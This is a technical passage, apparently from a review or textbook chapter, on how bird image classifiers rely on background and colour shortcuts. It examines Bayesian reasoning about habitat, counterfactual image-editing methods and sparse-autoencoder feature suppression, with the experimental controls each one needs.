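By Bayes' rule, how much a classifier should rely on the habitat depends on how often each kind of bird is found there. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each are in their usual habitat. A water background is then 19 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. Now suppose leaves hide part of a bird on a lake, and the visible part is ten times as likely for a landbird. The odds are 19 to 10 in favour of a waterbird, so "waterbird" will be right for about 66% of such birds. In the Waterbirds test set, both kinds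 are on water equally often, so the background doesn't help tell them apart, and the better answer for the same picture is "landbird", which will be right for 91% of such birds.

Habitat is therefore good evidence if the link between species and place is the same where people use the classifier as it was in the training photographs. This is more likely when the link comes from the animal's way of life, such as a diet of fish, than when it comes from photographers' choices or the position of one camera. Trap colour is an intermediate case. Some insects prefer yellow, so a trap's colour helps predict what it is likely to catch, but the link learned in training no longer holds if the traps are replaced with ones of a different colour.

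A classifier should ignore the background when the link between species and background may change, when mistakes on unusual combinations have serious consequences, or when the purpose is to learn about habitat. For example, if ecologists want to know whether a species has begun to move from forests into towns, a classifier that relies on forest backgrounds to identify it will tend to misidentify the first ones to arrive.

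One way to get some of both is to keep the two kinds of evidence apart:

$$P(\text{species} \mid \text{bird}, \text{habitat}) \propto P(\text{bird} \mid \text{species})\, P(\text{species} \mid \text{habitat})$$

This holds if birds of one species look the same in every habitat. The first factor would come from a classifier that sees only the bird, and the second from field records for the place and season. An ecologist could then update the second factor when the birds' habits change, or leave it out when surveying where they live, without retraining the classifier.

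## Exchanging bird parts and repainting plumage: counterfactual image edits

A counterfactual edit changes an animal's background while keeping the animal the same, or repaints the animal while keeping the background the same. Researchers use these edits to test whether a classifier relies on a cue. Ordinary photographs show only combinations of features that exist, but an editor can turn a red bird brown and keep the same branch and light.

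### Photographs with the wrong colours

An early measurement of this kind was a by-product of a project to colour black-and-white photographs. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) trained a network to predict the two numbers that, with lightness, specify each pixel's colour from the lightness of all the pixels. To check the results, they gave VGG-16, one of the networks from the cue-conflict test, several versions of 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

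| Colours in the photograph | Accuracy of VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| True colours | 68.3% |
| Colours predicted from the greyscale version | 56.0% |
| None (greyscale) | 52.7% |
| Colours copied from a random other photograph | 41.0% |

Copying colours from another photograph did more harm than removing colour, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' results for swapped colour channels. But the copied colours also add false outlines, which contribute to the loss. For example, if the other photograph shows a blue sky above a brown field, a false horizon may run across the bird.

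The second row is more informative. The colouring network received only the greyscale version, so its colours can't add information about that particular scene. They still raised accuracy by 3.3 points, and another team's colouring program raised it by 6.7. Part of the loss in greyscale must therefore come from how VGG-16 handles grey pictures, not from missing information. The colouring networks had learned from ImageNet what colour things usually are, so in a sense they did some of the recognition for VGG-16.

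These figures are averages over 1,000 categories, and the grass and sky changed colour along with the animals. They don't show whether a classifier mistakes a recoloured bird for a related bird or for something unrelated, such as a truck.

### Exchanging cells between two birds

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, compared two photographs at a time. Suppose a network labels a bird a Crested Auklet, and someone asks why it did not choose Red-faced Cormorant. A heat map may highlight the auklet's crown, neck and beak, but cormorants have those too. The method instead looks for the smallest part of the auklet that one would have to replace with part of a cormorant to change the answer. It works as follows:

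1. Take a photograph $I$ that the network assigns to species $c$, and another, $I'$, that it assigns to species $c'$.
2. Run both through the convolutional layers. In the VGG-16 that Goyal and colleagues trained on CUB, this turns each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 512 numbers in each cell.
3. Replace one cell of the first grid with one cell of the second, run the remaining layers, and record the score for $c'$. Do this for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible exchanges.
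4. Keep the exchange that raises the score most.
5. Search again among the remaining cells, and continue until the network predicts $c'$.

Let $f(I)$ be the grid for photograph $I$, and let $a$ be a list of 49 zeros and ones, with a one for each cell to replace. $P$ rearranges the cells of the second grid, so that any of them can go anywhere in the first. The edited grid is

$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a\circ P f(I')$$

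where $\circ$ multiplies each cell by its own zero or one. If $g_y$ is the score that the remaining layers give to species $y$, the aim is

$$\min_{a,P} \sum_i a_i \quad \text{such that} \quad c' = \arg\max_y \, g_y(f(I^*))$$

An exact search is impractical, since there are nearly 2.8 million ways to exchange even two cells. The step-by-step search is much faster but may miss a smaller solution.

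The network classified 79.4% of the CUB test photographs correctly. It changed its answer after an average of 7.4 exchanges when the second species was chosen at random, and 5.3 when the second species had similar attributes. The exchanged cells lay on the bird 97% of the time. In the examples that worked well, the first exchange replaced the head plumage, yellow spots on the wing or the wing's colouring. In a less successful example, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

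The method can also help explain mistakes. The network labelled a Red-winged Blackbird as a Bronzed Cowbird in a photograph where the red wing spot was hard to see. When Goyal and colleagues searched for an edit that would shift the prediction towards the correct species, the method copied in a red spot from another blackbird.

For a given bird, the best cell to replace was the same 78% of the time with a different photograph of the second species, but only 42% of the time with a different second species. The best cell should depend on the second species, because a bird may differ from one relative in its bill and from another in a wing spot.

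Unlike a heat map, an exchange changes what the later layers receive, so it certainly affects the answer. The answer is expected to change eventually, because replacing every cell would turn one bird into the other, so the evidence is how few cells are enough and where they are. As with masking, exchanging bills does not show whether the network responded to the bill's size or its colour.

### Heads for heads and wings for wings

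In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure with randomly chosen photographs of species that the network often confused. Only 8.3% of the exchanges involved the same body part in both birds. Replacing a wing with a head may well change the network's answer, but a person learns little from it.

To match the parts, they added a second network that had learned from unlabelled pictures and gives similar numbers to similar parts. If $u_i$ stands for its numbers for cell $i$ of the first bird and $u'_j$ for cell $j$ of the second, the match between the cells is

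$$m_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot u'_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_i \cdot u'_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the measure favours the closest match. The search then looks for the exchange with the highest value of

$$\log p_{c'} + \lambda \log m_{ij}$$

Here $p_{c'}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the second species after the exchange, and $\lambda$, which they set to 0.4, controls how much matching counts. They also let the search take cells from several photographs of the second species, since a bird's wing may be hidden in any one of them. To save time, in the final version they tried only the best-matching tenth of the possible exchanges.

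| Version | Same part in both birds | Exchanges needed | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Matching only | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| Several photographs only | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| Both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| Both, trying only the best matches | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Matching alone increased the number of exchanges from 5.5 to 6.8. The final version needs fewer than the original because it has more photographs to choose from. Often, the exchange that affects the network most makes no sense to a person, and the matched search tends to pass over such exchanges. This makes the explanations easier to follow but could also hide a flaw. If a network responded to a red patch anywhere in the picture, a search that only replaces wings with wings might never reveal it.

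Vandenhende and colleagues also tried to identify which property of an exchanged cell mattered. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 77 attributes, such as a striped wing, from the network's internal features, then estimated how much each contributed to the choice between two species. In one example, the wings differed in both colour and pattern, and pattern contributed more.

The top attribute differed between the two species in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% for the method of Goyal and colleagues. This score uses the CUB annotations as ground truth, so it measures whether an attribute separates the species, not whether the network relies on it. An analysis that correctly exposed a shortcut would therefore score lower.

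### Teaching people with the network's comparisons

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the exchanges could help people learn to identify birds. In each session, a student sorted nine training photographs into two species. After a mistake, the student saw a counterfactual explanation, a Grad-CAM heat map, or only a message that the answer was wrong. The student then classified five test photographs without help.

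The 26 participants were graduate students in machine learning, who completed an average of 6.2 sessions each. Accuracy was 78.77% with counterfactual explanations, 74.29% with heat maps and 71.09% with neither. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over heat maps only at 51%. Researchers usually expect 95%. In a smaller study with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, counterfactual explanations raised accuracy from 61.7% to 72.4%.

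Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, reported a much larger effect, from chance level to 95%, but according to Vandenhende and colleagues, that study used only one pair of species. SCOUT multiplies three heat maps instead of exchanging bird parts, which makes it 50 to 1,000 times faster than the exhaustive search. For a photograph of a cardinal and the alternative "Summer Tanager", another red bird, it highlights regions that count towards cardinal, don't count towards tanager, and make the network confident. It then does the reverse for a photograph of a tanager. The resulting heat maps are more specific, but the method doesn't test what happens when the bird changes.

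Vandenhende and colleagues compared all three methods on 155 pairs of species with 25 paid online workers. During the lesson, they blurred everything outside the highlighted regions so the workers could not learn from the rest of the bird. With randomly chosen photographs, accuracy was 80.5% for their method, 77.4% for SCOUT and 76.7% for the original exchanges. On another set, the figures were 82.1%, 62.8% and 64.3%, but they had picked those photographs because their method matched the parts better there, so the random set is the fairer comparison.

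Both the lessons and the tests used photographs from CUB, so even a large improvement would show only that the highlighted regions contain a visible difference between the birds in that dataset.

### Changing pixels with a diffusion model

Unlike exchanging internal cells, editing pixels produces a picture that a birdwatcher could inspect. Methods that do this often use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. They add noise to a photograph, and the model removes it in many small steps. Because the model learned from real photographs, the result usually looks like one.

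A classifier can steer this process. One can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score, and these values together form the gradient. Simply following the gradient tends to produce an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern that changes the prediction without changing anything a person would notice. The editor therefore calculates the gradient through the diffusion model as well:

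$$z \leftarrow z - \gamma \nabla_z f(D(z+\varepsilon))$$

Here $z$ is the picture so far, $\varepsilon$ is the added noise, $D$ stands for the denoising steps, $f$ is the score for the current class, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the change. Denoising removes much of the faint pattern, so the gradient favours changes that remain after denoising, such as darker hair on a face. The editor repeats the step until the classifier's prediction changes.

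Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) set out what such an edit should achieve in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. It should change the prediction, remain realistic, and change as few properties as possible. It should reflect how the classifier behaves in general instead of exploiting a quirk. Because a classifier may use several cues, the method should be able to find several different edits of the same photograph.

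To measure how many properties an edit changes, they used a network that scores a face on 40 attributes. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes in those scores, then

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of the other } |\Delta_i|}{\text{largest } |\Delta_i|}$$

If hair colour changes by 1 and the other attributes by an average of 0.1, sparsity is 0.9. For birds, a network trained on CUB's 312 attributes could measure the attribute changes.

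A realistic edit can still exploit a quirk of the classifier. Even among realistic pictures, the classifier's score may rise or fall sharply for no good reason, and a search for the smallest change is likely to find such places. Bender and colleagues tested for this by training a second network, with different starting values, to imitate the classifier. If an edit changes the classifier's answer but not the second network's, it probably exploited a quirk of the classifier.

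The table compares four editing methods on two tasks with photographs of faces. For the second task, the researchers created a shortcut by adding a copyright tag that correlated with smiling. "Confirmed" is the share of successful edits that also changed the imitator's answer.

| Method | Blond hair, changed | Blond hair, confirmed | Smiling with tag, changed | Smiling with tag, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
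| ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

DiME changed the answer for 88.5% of the faces in the second task, but the imitator confirmed only about one in eight of those edits. SCE, the method the paper introduces, follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, restores the original pixels wherever it can, and prevents a second edit from repeating the first. On the blond-hair task, some of SCE's edits changed the hair and others changed features associated with men and women, which suggests that the classifier used both.

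All these methods search for edits that change the classifier's prediction. This is useful for discovering an unknown shortcut, but it can't measure how often a cue matters. To measure reliance on plumage colour, a researcher has to choose the colour change in advance, apply it to every photograph, and count both the predictions that change and those that stay the same.

### Retraining on the edited pictures

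CFKD, one of the five repairs that Delzer and Bender compared, uses such edits as training pictures. In the version that Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe, it has four steps:

1. Edit each training picture until the classifier changes its answer.
2. Show the original and the edited picture to a teacher, who decides whether the property that defines the class has changed.
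3. If it hasn't, add the edited picture to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

If a classifier depends on blue to recognise Indigo Buntings, an image editor may turn a male brown, and the classifier may then name another species. An expert would probably say that the edited bird could still be a bunting, so the image would be added to the training set with that label. If the editor had instead enlarged the bill and added rusty wingbars, the bird would have become a grosbeak, and the expert would leave the image out.

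The experiments used the same kinds of pictures as Delzer and Bender's comparison, but the link between label and unwanted cue was slightly weaker in the four controlled datasets. None of the experiments involved birds. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and cue.

| Dataset | Before repair | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
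| Smiling | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The teacher in these tests was usually a network trained on data without the unwanted cue. When the teacher answered at random, the accuracy of a classifier for squares fell to chance, so extra pictures don't help if their labels are wrong. A human teacher also improved the squares classifier, though less than the network did.

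The quality of the edits also affected accuracy. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, replacing SCE with DiME lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 48.4%, while using ACE left it unchanged.

The unwanted cue for the follicles was size, and a rule that uses only size would classify 82% of the 1,507 pictures correctly. The edits changed the follicle's size before the repair and the cells inside it afterwards, so they showed what the network had relied on. But deciding that size was the wrong cue required a biologist's definition, because follicles do grow as they develop.

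### The freight car and the railway tracks

Gradient-based editing is slow, and an editor that follows one classifier's gradient may change hair colour, make-up and sex at once if they go together in the data. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, introduced DiDAE, a method that tries to change one property at a time and is up to 2,000 times faster. It works on the list of numbers $z$ that an encoder such as CLIP produces for a picture. A dictionary provides directions in which that list can change, each of which ideally stands for one property. To edit property $k$, the method calculates

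$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the direction, $c_k$ is the amount of the property in the picture, and $c'_k$ is the largest or smallest amount found in a set of other pictures. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ into a picture, using stored noise from the original to preserve its pose and layout.

The team applied this to a classifier that distinguished railway freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions from a sparse autoencoder. They counted an edit only if it changed the classifier's answer on the finished picture and the encoder's output showed that the intended property had changed. The direction with the most such edits changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Railway tracks came second, with 40 edits, and graffiti third.

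The direction for tracks turned out to correspond to a view straight down a line of rails. Many edits along this direction rebuilt the whole scene, sometimes without a car, and the classifier labelled the empty track a freight car. This makes it plausible that the classifier uses rails as a shortcut for recognising freight cars, but the edits changed the perspective, the rails and the car together, so they don't isolate the effect of the rails.

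One round of CFKD raised average accuracy over the four combinations of car and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. The improvement is hard to interpret because there were few mistakes to correct. Before this, the classifier had misidentified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. In groups that small, misclassifying one photograph changes the average by about a percentage point. The first author also decided which directions were spurious.

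The team got stronger evidence by planting a shortcut, selecting training photographs so that a jet of water appeared with fireboats but not with lifeboats. DiDAE ranked the water jet first, and retraining raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. The gain was largest where relying on the jet would have caused mistakes. This example also shows why the finished pictures are worth checking. Based on the internal numbers alone, a direction labelled "hertfordshire" should have changed 309 answers, but only four edits passed the full check.

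The case closest to species identification was a network that distinguished crocodiles from lizards. Some edits replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass and left the lizard unchanged. Retraining raised average accuracy from 57% to 64%.

Bender and colleagues (2026) also point out that some meaningless patterns fool many networks at once, so an edit can pass the imitator test without showing anything real. They therefore give most weight to whether retraining improves accuracy on real pictures. This is a sensible check on a set of edits as a whole, but it can't show that any particular edit changed only one property.

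### Repainting only the plumage

None of these experiments recoloured only the plumage and counted how many predictions changed across many photographs. Zhang and colleagues recoloured whole pictures, exchanging cells replaces colour and shape together, and the pixel edits involved faces, tissue, vehicles and backgrounds.

Researchers could run such an experiment with CUB, which includes an outline of each bird. They could keep the lightness of every pixel inside the outline and change only its two colour values. This would preserve light and dark barring but remove patterns made only of different hues. For example, the rusty wingbars on a blue grosbeak would become harder to see if the researchers painted the whole bird one hue.

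Fixed lightness also limits the choice of colours. A dark blue bird painted yellow at the same lightness comes out murky olive. A convincing yellow requires lighter feathers, so the edit changes lightness as well as hue. A generative editor could produce a more natural yellow bird, but it might also redraw the feathers, soften the shadows or alter the bill.

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, use an automatic check for unwanted changes. Their benchmark tests models that answer questions about pictures, but the check would work for birds too. One program outlines the object, and another compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. If $M$ is the outlined region, the check calculates

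$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{changed pixels in } M}{\text{all pixels in } M}, \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{changed pixels outside } M}{\text{all pixels outside } M}$$

An edit passes if $r_{\text{in}}$ is above 10% and $r_{\text{out}}$ is below 30%. The second limit is generous, because if a bird fills a fifth of the picture, an editor could change an area of background larger than the bird and still pass. Ding and colleagues also leave out edits that fail twice, so a final score may mainly reflect the pictures that are easy to edit.

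This kind of check can't show whether the texture inside the outline changed along with the colour. For edits that keep lightness fixed, the researcher could give each original photograph and its repainted version to a second classifier trained only on lightness. Its prediction should rarely change between the two. If it often does, the edits have altered more than colour.

### Controls for an edited bird

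Before changing any colour, the researcher should run each photograph through the editor without asking for a change. Some editors lose fine detail when they rebuild a picture, and this loss alone may change the classifier's prediction.

Another control is to make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image. Suppose repainting the plumage changes 30% of predictions, and an equally strong colour change to an equally large part of the background changes 22%. Most of the effect may then have little to do with plumage. If the network uses the background as a cue, this comparison understates the effect of plumage, so it would help to repeat the control edit in several places.

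Making an edit in both directions can reveal a one-sided rule. Under the mixed rule for the invented red and brown birds, painting red A birds brown changes the classifier's answer in only 16% of photographs, but painting brown B birds red changes it every time. A researcher who tried only the first edit would greatly underestimate the effect of colour.

Bird experts who haven't seen the classifier's answers should judge which species each edited bird most resembles, whether such a bird could exist, and whether the edit changed anything other than colour. If they too see a different species after the edit, the classifier's new answer may be reasonable. But a blue male bunting repainted in a female's brown should still be recognisable as a bunting.

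A repainted bird may also resemble nothing in the training set. A network hasn't been trained to label a bright green cardinal, so its output is weak evidence of how it identifies ordinary ones. This matters less if the new colour occurs naturally in the same species, because researchers can then compare the edited birds with real ones, although a male bunting painted brown won't match a female in every other detail. If a network misidentifies both the repainted males and real brown buntings in similar poses, reliance on blue is a good explanation. If it recognises the real brown birds and fails only on the painted ones, the edit probably caused the errors.

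## Blue Jay or Clark's Nutcracker: removing a colour feature inside the model

Repainting a bird in a photograph can change its texture along with its colour. Researchers can instead leave the photograph alone and weaken the colour in the numbers the model calculates from it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) did this with a photograph of a Blue Jay. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers in a form people can inspect and change, to find a feature that seemed to stand for blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the classifier's answer changed from Blue Jay to Clark's Nutcracker, a grey member of the same family.

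### Splitting an activation into features

They examined CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides a picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each of its 12 layers produces a list of 768 numbers, called an activation, for every patch.

A single number in the list is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes one explanation, which is that a network has more properties to represent than it has numbers. The network can represent them by giving each property its own direction, meaning a particular combination of increases and decreases across many of the numbers. Blue feathers would then have one direction and black barring another, and both directions could use some of the same numbers.

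A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Let $x$ be the activation of one patch. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns it into a much longer list of feature values $f$. The second half, the decoder, uses those values to rebuild the activation as $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$ and $b$ terms are parameters. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results, along with the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

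$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with every unit of feature activity, so training switches off features that contribute little. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

In the bird experiment, the list had 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 numbers in the activation. Without the penalty, so many features could reproduce the activation in countless ways, and none of them would need to match something a person would recognise. Stevens and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty just by making the feature values tiny and the directions long. They tried three values of $\lambda$ and chose among them by looking at the features each one produced.

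They trained the autoencoder on 100 million patch activations from layer 11, using ImageNet photographs. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues found that features progress from simple patterns in a vision transformer's early layers to more meaningful ones in its later layers. A feature from layer 11 is therefore more likely to represent something like blue feathers than blue in general.

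Training uses no labels, so researchers name each feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) report that the units of an autoencoder trained on a model such as CLIP are much more likely than the model's own units to respond to a single kind of thing.

### Removing one feature in six steps

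The intervention works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the model up to layer 11 and record the activation $x$ of each patch.
2. Encode $x$ into feature values $f$, and decode these into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. Calculate the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
4. Change the value of one feature, for example by setting "blue feathers" to zero, and keep all the others.
5. Decode the changed list into $\hat{x}'$ and add the error back, which gives $x' = \hat{x}' + e$.
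6. Put $x'$ in place of $x$, run the rest of the model and the classifier, and compare the new answer with the original one.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (3, 2, 0.4). A "blue" feature accounts for the first number and a "barred" feature for the second, but the autoencoder misses the third and reconstructs (3, 2, 0). The error is (0, 0, 0.4). When the researcher sets blue to zero, the decoder produces (0, 2, 0), and adding the error gives (0, 2, 0.4). If the researcher left out the error, the third number would disappear as well. That number might carry information about the edge of the bill, and losing it could change the classifier's answer even if the classifier didn't use colour.

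The activation therefore moves only along the direction of the chosen feature, as in DiDAE's edits, but separately for each patch.

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, give an idea of how much the error matters. They had the same CLIP model label the CUB birds by matching each picture to the species names, and it labelled 55.06% correctly. When they replaced its activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, accuracy fell to between 51.4% and 51.8%, even though they had removed no features. When they strengthened the active features and added only that change to the original activations, accuracy was 56.14%. Their autoencoder worked on a summary of the whole picture, not on patches, so the loss may differ in the Blue Jay experiment.

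However, if the autoencoder captured only part of the model's information about blue, the rest is in the error, and adding the error back returns it to the activation.

### Four birds and their new names

Stevens and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the 200 species in CUB to get species names. The classifier's input is a summary token, an extra list of numbers that combines information from all the patches. It scored 79.9%. The researchers then selected part of a bird, looked at the features that were active there, and suppressed one.

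| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Jay | "Blue feathers" | Clark's Nutcracker |
| Tropical Kingbird | "Yellow feathers" | Gray Kingbird |
| Canada Warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's Warbler |
| Purple Finch | "Red feathers" | Field Sparrow |

Each new answer is a species that looks similar but lacks the suppressed trait. The Gray Kingbird has a grey chest where the Tropical Kingbird has a yellow one, and the Field Sparrow has wing bars like the finch's but no red. This makes the examples more convincing than a change from Blue Jay to Mallard would be. But a classifier's second choice is often a similar species anyway, so an intervention that simply damaged the activation might well have produced the same answers.

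Stevens and colleagues present these as qualitative examples. They don't report how often suppressing "blue feathers" changes the answer across all the Blue Jay photographs, or what happens when they suppress another feature of the same bird. Their claim that such features allow reliable control therefore goes beyond the evidence from birds. They provide an online demonstration for repeating the experiments, and acknowledge that finding a useful feature still takes manual exploration.

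A second set of experiments gives some evidence on side effects. It used DINOv2, the encoder from the butterfly competition, with a classifier that labels each patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature in every patch changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" or "water" and hardly changed the other labels. Suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars from the labelling of another scene, but it also removed a van, so the feature covers more than its name suggests.

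Setting the feature to zero removes the model's evidence for blue feathers. The interactive tool also allows negative values, which the encoder never produces and which push the activation further than the absence of blue normally would. A change of answer at zero would be stronger evidence than one that needed a large negative value, but the descriptions of the four birds don't give the value used.

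### Controls with other features

Sharma's study of aircraft used a more controlled test. The model was a ConvNeXt network that sorted photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy, paired with an autoencoder with 8,192 features. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 patches where it was most active.

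Sharma set the feature to zero, either in that one patch or in the whole picture, and compared the result with two controls. One set a random feature to zero instead. The other encoded and decoded the activation without changing any feature, which was necessary because Sharma did not add the reconstruction error back. Separately, Sharma blurred the patch in the photograph itself and compared the result with blurring a random patch.

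The random control needs care because few features are active in any one patch. A feature chosen at random from the whole list is probably already at zero, so setting it to zero would change nothing. A fairer control would suppress a feature about as active as "blue feathers" in the same patches of the same bird.

As well as counting changed answers, Sharma measured the margin between the correct class $y$ and its closest competitor:

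$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x)$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$. Suppose suppressing blue lowers the Blue Jay's margin by 3 points in every photograph. The answer changes if the original margin was 2 points but not if it was 5, although the classifier relied on blue equally in both cases. Blurry or partly hidden birds tend to have small margins, so the number of changed answers depends on the quality of the photographs as well as how much the classifier relies on the cue.

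Sharma concludes that the information behind a prediction is often spread across several features and several parts of the picture. Removing one feature can then have little effect even if the property it represents matters a great deal. Kulkarni (2026) describes a related problem in language models, where an autoencoder may have separate features for algebra and geometry rather than a single one for mathematics. An autoencoder for birds might likewise have one feature for pale blue backs and another for dark blue wings. Suppressing only the first would leave much of the information about blue in place, so it would help to suppress all the blue features together and compare the result with suppressing each one alone.

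The summary token can also hide the classifier's reliance on colour. It collects information from the patches in every layer, so by layer 11 it may already contain some evidence of blue. Editing only the patches leaves that evidence in place. If the answer doesn't change, the classifier may still be using colour.

### Blue feathers or barred feathers?

A Blue Jay's wings are blue with black bars and white patches. A feature that responds to the bars and one that responds to the blue would be active in many of the same places, and the images that activate them most could look nearly identical. If someone mistakenly named the bar feature "blue feathers", suppressing it could still change the classifier's prediction from Blue Jay to Clark's Nutcracker, which has no bars on its wings. The experiment would then seem to show that the classifier relied on colour when it had used texture.

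The Canada Warbler's necklace is even harder to describe. It is a band of short black streaks across a yellow chest, and the feature might represent any of these properties or a combination of them.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, distinguish whether people can predict where a feature will be active in a new picture from whether they can name what it represents. With the Blue Jay, a person could predict the location perfectly by pointing to the wing and still confuse colour with texture.

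Some features have more than one meaning. One of Sharma's features was most active on the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737, but it also responded to the area around the engine. Only 737s activated it strongly, so it may have represented several traits of that aircraft at once. A bird feature that responded only to Blue Jays could combine blue, barring and crest in the same way. Suppressing it would change the answer without showing which of the three traits the classifier needed.

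### Turning the changed feature into a picture

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) try to separate such properties by making a feature's effect visible. Their method, RecSAEI, changes one feature, then converts the model's activations back into a picture. An earlier blog post, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, used a similar idea to give each feature a reference picture. A person checked 200 of these pictures and judged that 88% clearly showed the intended change.

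RecSAEI uses the encoders DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, with an autoencoder of 16,384 features. If $h_p$ is the activation of patch $p$, $z_{p,k}$ is the value of feature $k$ there, and $w_k$ is the feature's direction, the changed activation is

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

This is the same operation as in the Blue Jay experiment. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 4 makes it four times as strong. Gu and colleagues change only the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the feature's total activity, or the four most active patches if that set has fewer than four. They run the result through the encoder's last layer and then through a decoder that another team trained to produce pictures from such activations. Comparing the pictures with the feature weakened and strengthened shows what it adds.

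The photographs that activated one feature most strongly showed birds with pale tails. Judging by these photographs alone, the feature could have represented the tail's colour, its position, its prominence, or whether the bird was flying. When the team strengthened the feature, the tail became whiter, which suggests that the feature represents white tail feathers. In another case, two features were active in almost the same places, but one controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was.

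### Does the picture help to explain the feature?

To test this on a larger scale, Gu and colleagues selected 1,000 features for each combination of encoder and dataset. They left out features that were often active in the background. For each of the rest, they found five pairs of photographs that the encoder treated as very similar overall, but with the feature much more active in one than in the other. A judge received an explanation of the feature and had to choose the photograph where it was more active, so guessing would be right half the time.

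The judge was GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, for explanations containing different kinds of evidence. "Top images" are those in which the feature is most active, with the active areas highlighted, and "bottom images" are those in which it is least active. "Edited pictures" are the reconstructions with the feature weakened and strengthened.

| Evidence given to the judge | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | CUB, DINOv3 | CUB, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
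|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.1 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Top and bottom images and edited pictures | 74.8 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

The edited pictures raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.8 points in every comparison on the two bird datasets, and they also helped every time on a collection of car photographs. On ImageNet with DINOv3, they lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the judge had only top images and by 0.7 points when it had bottom images too. With SigLIP 2, they raised it by about half a point. Gu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's broader categories make its features easier to recognise without edited pictures. This could explain the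 small gain with SigLIP 2, but not the loss with DINOv3.

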